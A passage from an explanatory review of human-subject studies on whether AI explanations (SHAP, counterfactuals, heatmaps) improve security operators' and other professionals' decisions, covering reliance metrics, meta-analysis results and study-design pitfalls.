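# Do explanations help system operators during incident response? Evidence from human-subject studies

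## What is incident response, and what is an AI explanation meant to add?

Incident response is the work of detecting, diagnosing, containing and repairing a failure of a technical system, or an attack on it, and of reviewing the episode afterwards. This work is done by operators, the people who keep a technical system running or secure. They include on-call engineers for cloud services, control-room workers at industrial plants, and security analysts who look for intruders on a company's network. Operators have long relied on monitoring software, and more and more of it now contains a machine-learning model that raises alerts or proposes diagnoses. Many developers attach an explanation to the model's output, hoping it will help operators make better decisions.

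Only studies with human participants can show whether AI explanations help operators. Most of the direct evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to alerts. These teams chronically struggle with the number of alerts. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which analysts ignore 62%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The two figures come from different places, but together they suggest that a typical centre might see one alert from a real attack every two or three days, among about ten thousand others.

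### One alert, from triage to review

In an invented case, a detection model flags a login to a payroll clerk's account at 03:12. Someone entered 14 wrong passwords in six minutes, then the right one, from a country where the account had never been used. The model scores every login between 0 and 1 and raises an alert for any score above 0.50. It gives this login a score of 0.80.

The first decision is triage: whether the alert is real, how severe it is and who should handle it. In many SOCs it falls to a Tier 1 analyst. In the division of labour that Rastogi and colleagues describe, Tier 1 validates alerts, judges their severity and escalates them. Tier 2 investigates incidents, connects related events and tries to establish who was behind them. Tier 3 hunts for attackers whom no alert has caught, does forensic work and refines the detection rules. (The tiers also want different things from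 an explanation.)

Our Tier 1 analyst first considers harmless causes. The clerk may be on holiday, with a phone that kept retrying an old password. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for a preliminary review at this point to verify the incident and estimate how severe and urgent it is. It recommends prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attacker seems to have got and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. The analyst finds no travel booking, cannot reach the clerk, and escalates.

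Tier 2 now takes over the diagnosis and must establish what happened, in what order, on which machines and why. The logs show that the intruder read mail for nine minutes and set up a rule forwarding messages to an outside address. The clerk had reused a password that leaked from a shopping site, and the 14 failed attempts used variations of it. The incident may extend beyond this one account. Nelson and colleagues list the size of an incident among the hardest things to determine, and warn that a superficial search can leave the attacker active on other machines indefinitely.

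Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. An analyst can lock the clerk's account and end its open sessions without asking anyone, and some organisations let software do this automatically. But if the intruder has reached the payroll server two days before payday, shutting it down would also stop salaries from being paid, so that decision may belong to the organisation's leadership. Responders should talk to the legal department before leaving an intruder connected in a controlled environment to gather evidence. If an outside firm runs the SOC, its contract should state what the firm may switch off without asking. After containment, responders repair the damage. They delete the forwarding rule, reset the password and check that the restored systems are clean before putting them back into use.

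The review draws on what people wrote down during the incident. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google. An automated alert or an employee's report opens a ticket, where analysts record their hypotheses, the evidence and each action they take. Because they write during the investigation, a ticket can contain contradictory or outdated statements. When the investigation ends, an analyst condenses the ticket into a summary for the people affected, auditors, and colleagues who want to learn from the case. The 2012 version of the US guidance also put lessons at the end of the incident response cycle, at a time when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as somebody notices them.

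An engineer responding to a failing payment service goes through much the same stages, but the cause is a faulty software release instead of an intruder, and the engineer rolls back the release instead of locking the account.

At each of these stages, a model could supply an answer, such as whether the activity is hostile, what the root cause is, or whether to lock the account. But *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) points out that a technician who looks after thousands of networked devices can learn little from an anomaly score alone about what went wrong or which remedy to choose. An explanation should add grounds that the operator can check against knowledge the model lacks, such as the clerk's holiday plans. In triage it might point to the facts worth checking first, and in diagnosis it might narrow the search. If analysts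 ask a manager to shut down a payroll server, an explanation would at least give the manager a reason to agree or refuse.

### Four explanations of the same alert

Explanations come in several forms, and the clerk's alert can carry any of them.

| Type | The alert, explained |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Starting score 0.10; failed logins +0.45; new country +0.25; final score 0.80 |
| Plain language | This login looks hostile because it followed 14 failed passwords in six minutes and came from a country where the account had never been used. |
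| Rule | If there are more than 10 failed passwords within 10 minutes and the country is new, raise an alert. |
| Counterfactual | If the login had come from the clerk's usual country, the score would have been 0.40 and there would have been no alert. |

Unlike the plain sentence, a feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the model's output, but the operator still has to work out what "failed logins +0.45" means for the case at hand. The rule lets the operator predict which future logins will set off an alert. It is an exact explanation if the detector just applies that rule. If the detector is a learned model, the rule summarises its behaviour and may be wrong for some logins.

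The counterfactual describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. This suits the way people tend to ask for reasons. Sipple and Youssef draw on a review of the social sciences which concluded that good explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened instead of another. Our counterfactual makes this contrast by changing the country. It would be equally true to say that without the failed passwords the score would have been 0.20, also with no alert, so somebody has to choose which counterfactual the operator sees.

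### Where the attribution scores come from

The figures 0.45 and 0.25 are Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed in the 1950s a way of dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part. The calculation needs the model's score for every combination of the features:

- neither feature: 0.10
- failed logins only: 0.40
- new country only: 0.20
- both: 0.80

Together, the two features raise the score by 0.70. Failed logins alone add 0.30, and a new country alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, so it isn't obvious how to divide it between them. Shapley's method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes.

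If failed logins enter first, they add 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the new country then adds 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the new country enters first, it adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and failed logins then add 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The averages are:

- failed logins: (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45
- new country: (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25

They sum to 0.70, the whole of the rise. In effect the method splits the joint 0.30 down the middle.

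Because the attributions add up to the score, an operator who reads "new country +0.25" may conclude that without the new country the score would have been 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, still high enough for an alert. It would actually have been 0.40, too low for an alert. The attribution is correct, but it is an average over the different orders in which the features can be added, and the operator wanted to know the effect of one particular change. The counterfactual shows that effect directly.

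Real detectors have far more than two features, and even ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, therefore usually estimates the values or uses the model's structure to avoid going through every order. LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the attribution.

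Both methods also require a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, since a login, for example, always comes from some country. In practice, the software substitutes baseline values, which are ordinary values used for comparison, and the result can depend heavily on which baseline is used. Sipple and Youssef illustrate this with an anomaly that lies equally far from two clusters of normal behaviour. The anomaly is attributed entirely to the first feature when compared with one cluster and entirely to the second feature when compared with the other. They regard both attributions as valid. Their own method compares each anomaly with the nearest normal example and shows the technician that example along with the scores, so the technician at least knows what the anomaly was compared with.

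### A description of the model, and perhaps of nothing else

An attribution describes how the model arrived at its score, not necessarily what caused the incident. The clerk's login would have had the same features, the same score of 0.80 and the same attributions if the clerk had been abroad with a phone that still had last month's password saved. Sipple and Youssef therefore have the software report symptoms, while a person who knows the system infers the fault and chooses the treatment. In one of their test cases, the temperature sensor in an office building's ventilation unit failed intermittently, which pushed the unit's airflow readings far above where they should have been. An attribution that put all the weight on airflow could accurately describe how the detector reached its score and still lead the technician to check the wrong part.

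In security, too, an explanation can highlight the right part of a log entry without telling the analyst what it means. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of an entry that records a failed password for a non-existent user called "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. All eight attribution methods they describe, including SHAP and LIME, would highlight "admin", and most would highlight the address. The first half of the address matters most to an analyst, because addresses beginning 192.168 belong to private networks. The attempt therefore probably came from a machine inside the organisation, either one that an intruder already controls or one with a badly configured script. A weight next to the address conveys none of this, so the analyst has to supply it.

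Even an explanation that is true of the model can be unhelpful about the world, and some explanations are not true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a text generator explains our alert with the sentence "The login is suspicious because it took place at three in the morning." Most analysts would find this convincing, but the model's only inputs are failed logins and countries, so the explanation is plausible but entirely unfaithful. The paper gives a similar example, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decision. This training rewards text that people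 would find convincing but does nothing to make the text match how the model works.

A faithful but implausible explanation looks worse than a convincing but unfaithful one, yet it may be more useful. If a detector has learned to flag every account with a hyphen in its name, a faithful attribution will put a large weight on the hyphen. Operators will see that this is absurd and discover a defect in the detector. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is dangerous for an operator under time pressure because nothing about it prompts a second look.

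In the two-feature example, anyone can test faithfulness by rerunning the model four times. For a large model, researchers rely on indirect tests instead, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the score drops. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. If the clerk really was on the beach, the alert is false, but the attributions still sum to 0.70.

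### Trust, reliance and how to count mistakes

Many studies ask operators whether they trust a system more when it provides explanations. Trust is an attitude, the operator's stated or felt willingness to depend on the AI, while reliance is behaviour, whether the operator's decision follows the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons people follow advice, whatever they think of its source. An analyst with sixty alerts waiting may close one on the AI's advice despite having a low opinion of the AI, and a colleague who admires it may still check everything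 because the shift leader insists.

Reliance can fail in two directions. Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this over-reliance rate. The under-reliance rate is the equivalent measure for correct AI advice that people reject. In an invented example, an operator judges 20 alerts as hostile or harmless, with an AI that is right on 14 and wrong on 6. The figures represent averages over many operators, since a difference of one alert for one person would mean nothing.

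| | AI's answer only | AI's answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 14) | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 6) | 2 | 5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 13 of 20 (65%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Over-reliance | 2 of 6 (33%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Under-reliance | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Correct decisions | 11 + 4 = 15 (75%) | 13 + 1 = 14 (70%) |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question produces the right one, so the 4 and the 1 count as correct decisions. With the explanation, agreement rises from 65% to 90% while accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The operator gets two more alerts right by accepting more good advice and three more wrong by accepting more bad advice. A researcher who measured only agreement, or only trust, would probably have reported that the explanation helped.

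With the explanation, the operator has lost most of the ability to tell good advice from bad. Without it, the operator followed 79% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones. With it, the operator followed 93% and 83%, which is close to following everything. This is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treats the difficulty of telling one case from another as a separate source of loss.

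Whether more agreement helps or hurts also depends on how often the AI is right. If the operator's four percentages stay the same but the AI is right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the explanation raises accuracy from about 78% to about 89%. In this example, the explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. A study's result may therefore reverse with a stronger or weaker AI, even if people respond to explanations in the same way.

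Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so two operators with 14 correct decisions each can have done very different amounts of damage. Escalating a harmless login wastes half an hour of somebody's time, but if an operator closes a real intrusion as harmless, the company may lose its payroll data.

Published rates are also not always comparable, because researchers divide by different numbers. Some of the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect apply to experiments in which people first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their minds. The over-reliance formula for these experiments divides the number of switches from a right decision to a wrong one by the number of cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. Suppose our operator, before seeing any advice, had judged 13 of the 20 alerts correctly and disagreed with the AI on 11. In the condition without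 an explanation, the operator ended up sharing two wrong answers with the AI. One was a mistake the operator had already made alone, and the other was a switch. This formula gives 1 in 11, or 9%, for behaviour that comes out as 33% in the table.

About half of the 22 experiments use another pair of measures for such two-step decisions. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. For our operator, these would be 3 of 6 and 4 of 5. An advantage of these measures is that they exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so neither influenced the other. But they require a first decision made without help, and an analyst doesn't make one when the alert arrives with the AI's verdict attached.

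### What a study has to compare

An AI explanation always comes with an answer, which has its own effect on the operator. To separate the two effects, a study needs three conditions, tested on separate groups or on the same participants: no AI, the AI's answer only, and the AI's answer with an explanation. The difference in results between the first two conditions measures the answer's effect, and the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds.

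Our operator was right on 13 of 20 alerts (65%) without help, 15 (75%) with the AI's answer, and 14 (70%) with the answer and the explanation. A study that left out the answer-only condition would compare 65% with 70% and attribute the five-point gain to "explainable AI". In fact, the answer alone raised accuracy by ten points, and adding the explanation lowered it by five. The AI's own accuracy was 70%. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* (2025) uses the term complementarity for cases in which human involvement improves on what the AI would achieve by itself. By that definition, the operator achieved complementarity with the answer alone, but not when the explanation was added.

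The AI must also be wrong some of the time, because otherwise over-reliance cannot occur. Had the researchers shown only the 14 alerts on which the AI was right, accuracy would have gone from 79% to 93%, and the explanation would have looked excellent. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately included wrong suggestions in a laboratory task unrelated to SOC work, in which online participants look for the way out of a maze. One group sees the exit that a simulated AI suggests, and another also sees the AI's proposed path. In their first experiment, participants with easy and medium mazes each saw 30 test mazes, and the suggestion was wrong in exactly six. The team chose this 80% accuracy because people working alone had managed about 84% in pilot tests. If an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their scores, and it becomes hard to tell whether they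 understood and used an explanation or were merely nudged to obey.

They also gave each maze four possible exits, so somebody guessing at random would agree with 25% of the AI's wrong answers, which would count as over-reliance. On a yes-or-no question, that rate would be 50%. Triage is often a yes-or-no question, so an over-reliance rate of 50% in a triage study may reflect guessing as much as deference, and the AI-only group's rate is again the one to compare it with.

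Security studies that measure accuracy also have to depart from real conditions by including many more real attacks than an analyst would see in a working day. If only one alert in ten thousand matters, an analyst who closes every alert unread is right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy would tell researchers little. The studies usually include more AI errors too. Participants who see a wrong answer every few minutes may well stay warier than an operator who has not seen one for a month, so over-reliance could be more common in the field than in the laboratory.

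Most of what researchers know about these rates comes from people who are not operators. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers doing tasks such as judging hotel reviews or classifying birds. Nearly all of the tasks had one correct answer. Such tasks are reasonably similar to triage but not much like diagnosis, where a proposed root cause can be half right, or right but useless, and an engineer may use one sentence from it and discard the rest. It is then unclear what to count in the numerator of either rate, so studies of diagnosis have to use other measures, such as the time people need to find the fault or experts' ratings of the result.

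## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's answer alone?

On average, people who see an explanation with the AI's answer are only slightly more accurate than people who see the answer alone. The clearest exceptions are visual tasks, where an explanation can point to a spot that a trained person can check quickly. Few studies have tested this directly in security, and the closest controlled experiment found no improvement.

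### Blocking malicious domains

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who worked with an AI to block malicious internet domains. Attackers register these domains to host fake login pages or send instructions to infected machines. Blocking one cuts off the attack, but blocking a supplier's domain by mistake stops legitimate work. Each participant worked under only one condition (a between-subjects design), so nobody carried practice or expectations from one version of the tool to another.

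Explanations did not improve performance. Overload is unlikely to be the reason, because participants did not report a higher task load with explanations. But they trusted the AI less after working with explanations. Their comments suggest that this was because they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and seeing the AI's threshold may have made the case look more ambiguous.

In the case of the payroll clerk's login, for example, an analyst who sees only a score of 0.80 may take it as strong evidence of an attack. If the analyst also sees that the new country contributed 0.25 to the score, and knows that the clerk's department has just moved its work abroad, the alert looks weaker. Doubting the alert leads to a better decision only if the model was wrong.

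In earlier interviews with security experts, Roch (2024) found that an AI's transparency influenced how much they trusted it. In the experiment, transparency reduced trust, contrary to what many developers assume.

Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result. Participants in the study of *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI tool for investigating intrusion alerts, rated statements such as "The AI is dependable" and "I am wary of the AI" on a seven-point scale. An analyst would give less trusting answers after spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning, but also after finding the explanation confusing, so the ratings don't show whether the analyst learned something useful about the model. Performance is the better guide, and it did not improve in the domain-blocking experiment.

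Still, 139 people are too few to rule out a small benefit. If half of them saw explanations and half did not, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.48 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for this kind of research. It would probably have missed a benefit half that size. Detecting smaller effects requires far more participants or pooled data from many experiments.

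### The average across 33 studies

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that had a right and a wrong answer, and Haag compared the share they got right. Because the tasks varied in difficulty, Haag expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary within a group.

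| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Advantage in standard deviations (95% interval) | Chance that a random member of the explanation group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 64% |
| The AI's answer only | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 53% |

The last column converts the advantage *d*, measured in standard deviations, into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two people's scores is also normally distributed. Its mean is *d*, and its standard deviation is √2 because the two variances add. The chance is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 64% for *d* = 0.52 and 53% for *d* = 0.09, compared with 50%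 if explanations had no effect.

If individual scores in a triage study had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an advantage of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions per hundred alerts, and an advantage of 0.09 would mean about one more. An experiment would need roughly 1,940 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference, so the result of the domain-blocking experiment is compatible with Haag's average.

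Most of the benefit over no support thus seems to come from the AI's answer. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 doesn't give the answer's exact contribution, because the two comparisons draw on different sets of studies, but the difference is large. An older meta-analysis of nine articles (Schemmer et al., 2022) also found that explanations added only a small, statistically non-significant benefit over the AI's answer alone.

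An average of 0.09 could still include explanations that help a lot and others that do harm. Haag estimates that about half the variation between results in this comparison reflects real differences rather than chance. Removing five unusual results out of the 68 lowers that share to 15% but barely changes the average, which becomes 0.10, so those five must have roughly cancelled each other out. The benefit was probably small in most of the other results.

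### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Haag also used a standard tool for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias. Its criteria include whether researchers assigned people to groups at random, whether they dropped participants afterwards, and whether they might have reported only their more favourable results. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

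Explanations had a larger benefit over the AI's answer alone in studies with a higher risk of bias. The benefit was 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The low-risk figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It means a random person with explanations has a 51% chance of outscoring a random person with only the AI's answer. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant.

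The case for adding an explanation to the AI's answer is weaker in the better experiments, although there are only four high-risk studies, and they may differ from the rest in their tasks as well as their methods. The case for giving people the answer itself does not weaken in this way. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies found a larger advantage (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

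### No clear winner among explanation types

If explanations add little on average, perhaps only one type helps. Haag compared three types. Feature attributions had an advantage of 0.11 over the AI's answer alone (interval 0.02 to 0.19). The advantage was 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). The counterfactual category also included rules stating which features are enough to determine the model's answer.

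The data don't show whether the three types of explanation differ in how well they work. Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, but the other two intervals are wider and both contain 0.11. A direct test for differences between the types gave a p-value of 0.49, which means that differences at least this large would turn up about half the time if the types were equally good. That result doesn't establish that they are equally good. The data contain no separate category for plain-language explanations.

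Haag thinks the fit between an explanation and a task matters more than the type of explanation. A counterfactual might suit somebody exploring how a system behaves but slow down somebody who has to sort items quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Haag also could not test whether the AI's accuracy changes the benefit, because too few studies reported suitable measures or varied enough. This omission is important because an explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will help if the AI is accurate and hurt if it is not.

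### What the average leaves out

To keep the experiments comparable, Haag removed 82 reports during the final selection because they had no control group that worked unaided or saw only the AI's answer. Evidently, many explainable AI studies with human participants cannot show whether an explanation improved performance.

He removed another 47 because the same people worked under several conditions, so practice in one could affect the next. Another 37 lacked an objective right-or-wrong measure of performance, and 19 gave the explanation only after the task. The last group matters for operators, who might learn from an explanation of yesterday's alert and do better tomorrow. The average of 0.09 leaves out any such benefit. It also leaves out any saving in time or effort, because Haag measured only accuracy.

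The tasks also differ greatly from incident response. Participants judged whether a mushroom was edible, a hotel review was fake or a borrower would repay a loan. They also identified the city in a Street View photograph and looked for rotten strawberries. Haag describes one sample as medical, and none of the tasks comes from security operations.

This could bias the average for operators in either direction. An experienced analyst can check an explanation against knowledge that a member of the public lacks, which should make the explanation more useful. But the analyst also needs less help, and may have firm criteria like those that participants applied in the domain-blocking experiment. The control groups could matter too, because in some studies the people without explanations still saw how confident the AI was in its answer. A confidence score already helps people judge when to be careful,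 so an explanation may have less to add.

### A heatmap on a circuit board

Some experiments with professionals found much larger benefits. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested workers at a Siemens electronics factory and radiologists in the United States. The participants were not incident responders, but they did this kind of work for a living, and the experiments compared the AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation.

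The factory workers each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of electronic products and reject the defective ones, such as those with a missing or wrong component. Everyone saw a reference image of a faultless product and an AI quality score between 0 and 100. One group also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours the parts of the image where the AI located a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in their performance had to come from the heatmap. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

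| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

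Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on defective items and accuracy on faultless ones. When defects are rare, as real threats are among SOC alerts, this measure prevents people from scoring well by approving everything.

With the heatmap, the factory workers accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice. The gain of 7.7 percentage points is about one standard deviation of the workers' scores, roughly eleven times Haag's average. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

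The AI alone would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did considerably worse on average, partly because they overruled it when it was right. Among workers who also saw the heatmap, 73% beat the AI, a result called complementarity. The evidence comes from 48 workers on a single shift at one factory, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. Their balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but they found no more lesions than before. The whole gain came from X-rays without lesions, where the false alarm rate fell from about 32% to 23%. They followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. An operator in a security operations center might welcome the same tradeoff, since false alarms take up so much of the working day. The tradeoff would be a bad one if the AI often missed real attacks, and the AI in this study found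 only 71.4% of the lesions on its own.

Jourdan (2024) found a similar result in aviation. Pilots used different machine-learning systems to spot other aircraft in 222 recorded flight simulations. When a system made mistakes, pilots trusted it less and performed worse, but explainable output significantly reduced both declines.

### What differed in the task

In the factory, a worker could check the explanation almost immediately. The heatmap coloured a corner of the board, and the worker compared that corner with the same corner of the reference image. If the component was there, the AI was wrong. The screen showed everything needed to check the AI's answer, and the worker knew what a good board looked like.

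A lung lesion is harder to judge, because the area a heatmap highlights may still be ambiguous after a second look. This could explain why factory workers overruled more of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps than without them, while radiologists overruled fewer.

As with the clerk's login, the facts an analyst needs to judge a suspicious domain are often not in the explanation. The analyst may need to know who registered the domain, which machines contacted it and whether a colleague in purchasing recognises it. An explanation can correctly list the features that raised the score and still leave the analyst with the same work to do.

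Even when people can see the picture themselves, however, an explanation may not help. In one experiment that Haag includes, participants classified photographs of animals and objects, including breeds of dog. Explanations did not consistently improve their accuracy over the AI's answer alone, and sometimes lowered it. A highlighted ear is probably little use to somebody who doesn't know which breed has ears like that, whereas the factory workers had the knowledge they needed to use the heatmap.

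Expertise does not guarantee a benefit either, as the domain-blocking experiment shows. Explanations may help most when they point to checkable evidence and the operator knows how to read it. In security, that might be a phishing email with the mismatched link highlighted, or a process that runs from a folder where no legitimate program belongs. At an industrial plant, it might be a sensor reading shown next to the same reading on a normal day. These are guesses from a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of them changed only how easy the explanation was to check.

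### Can a bundled tool show what its explanations add?

One security study reports far larger gains than any of these. Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, tested a tool they built, ExTriage, with 24 professional SOC analysts from three organisations. The average time to triage an alert fell from 47 seconds to 8.2, accuracy rose, and false positives fell by 70.8%. If the explanations caused all of these gains, their effect would be unusually large for an operator aid.

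ExTriage combines four components: a classifier that labels each alert, SHAP attributions, a counterfactual sentence, and a ranking that moves likely false alarms to the bottom of the queue. False positives, measured after analysts made their decisions, fell from 17.1% at baseline to 5.0% with the whole framework. This comparison might help an organisation decide whether to buy the whole tool, but it provides almost no evidence about explanations, because a better classifier or a better-ordered queue could produce some of the drop without any explanation. Poinkar and Kazi nevertheless cite the drop in support of counterfactuals.

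Their study of analysts comes closer to an answer. All 24 worked under three conditions, with 30 alerts in each:

| What the analyst saw | Average time per alert |
|---|---|
| Label only | 47.3 seconds |
| Label and SHAP attribution | 15.4 seconds |
| Label, SHAP attribution and counterfactual | 8.2 seconds |

Accuracy was higher with SHAP than with the label alone, and adding the counterfactual raised it by a further 7.3%. In principle, this is the comparison a study of explanations needs.

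Poinkar and Kazi report that analysts who saw only the AI's label took 47.3 seconds, and that analysts who worked without the AI took about 47 seconds. If these are separate measurements, the label saved no time, while a chart of the AI's reasons saved more than half a minute, which would be surprising. If they are the same measurement described in two ways, the study may have no condition in which analysts saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

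The order of the conditions is another problem. When the same people work under several conditions, researchers normally vary the order between participants so that practice affects each condition equally. Poinkar and Kazi do not report doing this. If everyone began with the label only and finished with the full explanation, they had already triaged 60 alerts before reaching the fastest condition. Practice alone is unlikely to make people almost six times faster, but it could account for part of the difference. Haag's criteria would have excluded this study for that reason.

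ExTriage typically takes 3.8 seconds to produce its full output. If the 8.2 seconds include that wait, analysts spent about 4.4 seconds reading the alert, the chart and the counterfactual and deciding. The factory workers needed about as long to inspect one image. Poinkar and Kazi suggest that counterfactuals help analysts reach a decision on ambiguous alerts. The analysts may also have been fast because they stopped checking and accepted the label.

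Higher accuracy does not rule out this second possibility. The classifier was right on more than 97% of the records in its benchmark test. If it did nearly as well on the alerts in the study, analysts could have improved their scores by agreeing with it every time. The over-reliance rate would help settle the question, but Poinkar and Kazi do not report it.

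## What do operators do with feature attributions?

Operators say that feature attributions show them where to look first. In experiments, attributions changed which facts people considered but did not make their decisions more accurate. When researchers logged what analysts did at work, they found that the analysts rarely opened the explanations.

### Judging alerts with and without SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants, mostly students rather than operators. Each alert was a case that a model had labelled positive, and participants had to decide whether the model was right. The task resembles the first step in triage, deciding whether an alert is real.

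In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates each judged ten people from census data whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person, the model's confidence in that case and its average confidence. They then saw the same people with a SHAP chart added and could change their answers. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the chart and 61% afterwards.

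The researchers tested these results with McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. If the chart made no difference to accuracy, the two numbers should be about equal. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The published statistics imply that about 74 of the 978 answers changed for the better and 62 for the worse, so about one in seven changed, with little net effect on accuracy. Some students might have changed their minds on a second look even without the chart.

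The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than five percentage points, the margin they chose. In both tests, they counted each student's ten answers as if they came from ten people, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. Students reported almost the same mental effort with SHAP as without it.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP. They judged a model's predictions about pupils' mathematics results, using 13 facts about each pupil. Each participant saw some alerts with SHAP and others without, and never saw the same alert twice. Again there was no significant difference in accuracy, but this result is much less precise. The 95% interval for SHAP's effect runs from halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

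After the first experiment, small groups of students wrote 22 reports on how they had told right predictions from wrong ones. They relied mainly on the facts about each person, then on the model's confidence score, and less on the SHAP values. Their reliance on the confidence score worried Weerts and colleagues because such scores are often poorly calibrated. For example, a model may be right much less than 80% of the time when its score is 80%.

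### Later tests with fraud analysts

Students judging census records may not behave like professionals. Later experiments tested fraud analysts, who work through a queue of transactions flagged by a model, although they do not keep technical systems running or secure.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three attribution methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. Analysts decided faster with the model's score and an explanation than with the transaction data alone, but were not significantly more accurate. With explanations, they also agreed with one another more often than when they saw only the data and the score. This may appeal to a team that wants consistent decisions, but agreement doesn't mean the decisions are correct.

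Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, the actual rate, instead of half as in the earlier experiment. Analysts could now escalate a transaction as well as accept or reject it, and the researchers measured the money lost through wrong decisions instead of counting all mistakes equally. They also added random and irrelevant explanations as placebos. If analysts do as well with a random chart as with a real one, the benefit doesn't come from what the chart contains.

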